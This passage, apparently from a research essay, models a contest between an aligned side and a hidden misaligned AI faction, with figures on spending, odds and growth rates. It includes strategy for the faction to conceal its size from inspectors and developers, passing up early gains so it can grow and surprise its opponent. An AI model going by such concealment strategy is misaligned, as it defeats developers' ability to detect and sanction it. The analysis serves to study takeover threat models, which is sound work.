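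Mohseni's model of how humans and AI might peacefully divide resources gives a reason to expect unequal stakes. In the part of the model that assumes the AI's goals are insatiable, each extra unit of resources becomes worth more to the AI, relative to its worth to humans, as the AI grows more capable. But people who expect defeat to be permanent may value winning far more than anything else they could do with their time.

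The figures also describe a single contest. A faction that expects a decisive contest later has a reason to pass up smaller gains that would reveal its size. In the even-odds case, a 30% faction gains 0.213 of the prize if its share is still hidden and 0.09 if it is not. It should pass up an early opportunity that would reveal its size unless the opportunity is worth more than about 12% of the later prize. That threshold falls to about 6% if there is an even chance that inspectors will learn its size in the meantime anyway.

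The hidden faction's share of resources can also change between rounds. Mohseni finds that if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably sanctions the misaligned ones. A sanction can be any loss, such as retirement by the developer or the departure of customers. Suppose a faction starts with 10% and its resources grow 10% per quarter relative to the aligned side's. It would reach 30% in about 14 quarters. Removing one member in 11 each quarter would stop the growth, but only if the developer could find them, so hiding helps a faction grow as well as surprise its opponent.

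Finally, the aligned side has to estimate the odds correctly. Suppose it thinks the 30% share has a 10% probability when the two shares are actually equally likely. It then wins 69% of the time instead of 77%, and its average gain falls from 0.645 to 0.599.

Overestimating the danger can help. The table is for a case where the 30% share really has a 10% chance and the faction knows how much the aligned side will spend.

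| Aligned side's spending | 10% faction's chance | 30% faction's chance | Aligned side's average chance | Aligned side's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.093, correct estimate | 8.3% | 53.3% | 87.2% | 0.779 |
| 0.124, as if the odds were even | 0% | 46.2% | 95.4% | 0.830 |
| 0.21, as if the faction certainly held 30% | 0% | 30% | 97.0% | 0.760 |

A moderate overestimate leaves the aligned side better off because it makes the small faction give up. Preparing fully for the large faction lowers the aligned side's average gain by about 0.02 compared with a correct estimate, but nearly eliminates the risk of defeat. However, the small faction gives up only because it expects the extra spending. If the aligned side spent 0.124 while the faction expected 0.093, both factions would fight as before and the aligned side's average gain would be 0.772, slightly less than with a correct estimate.
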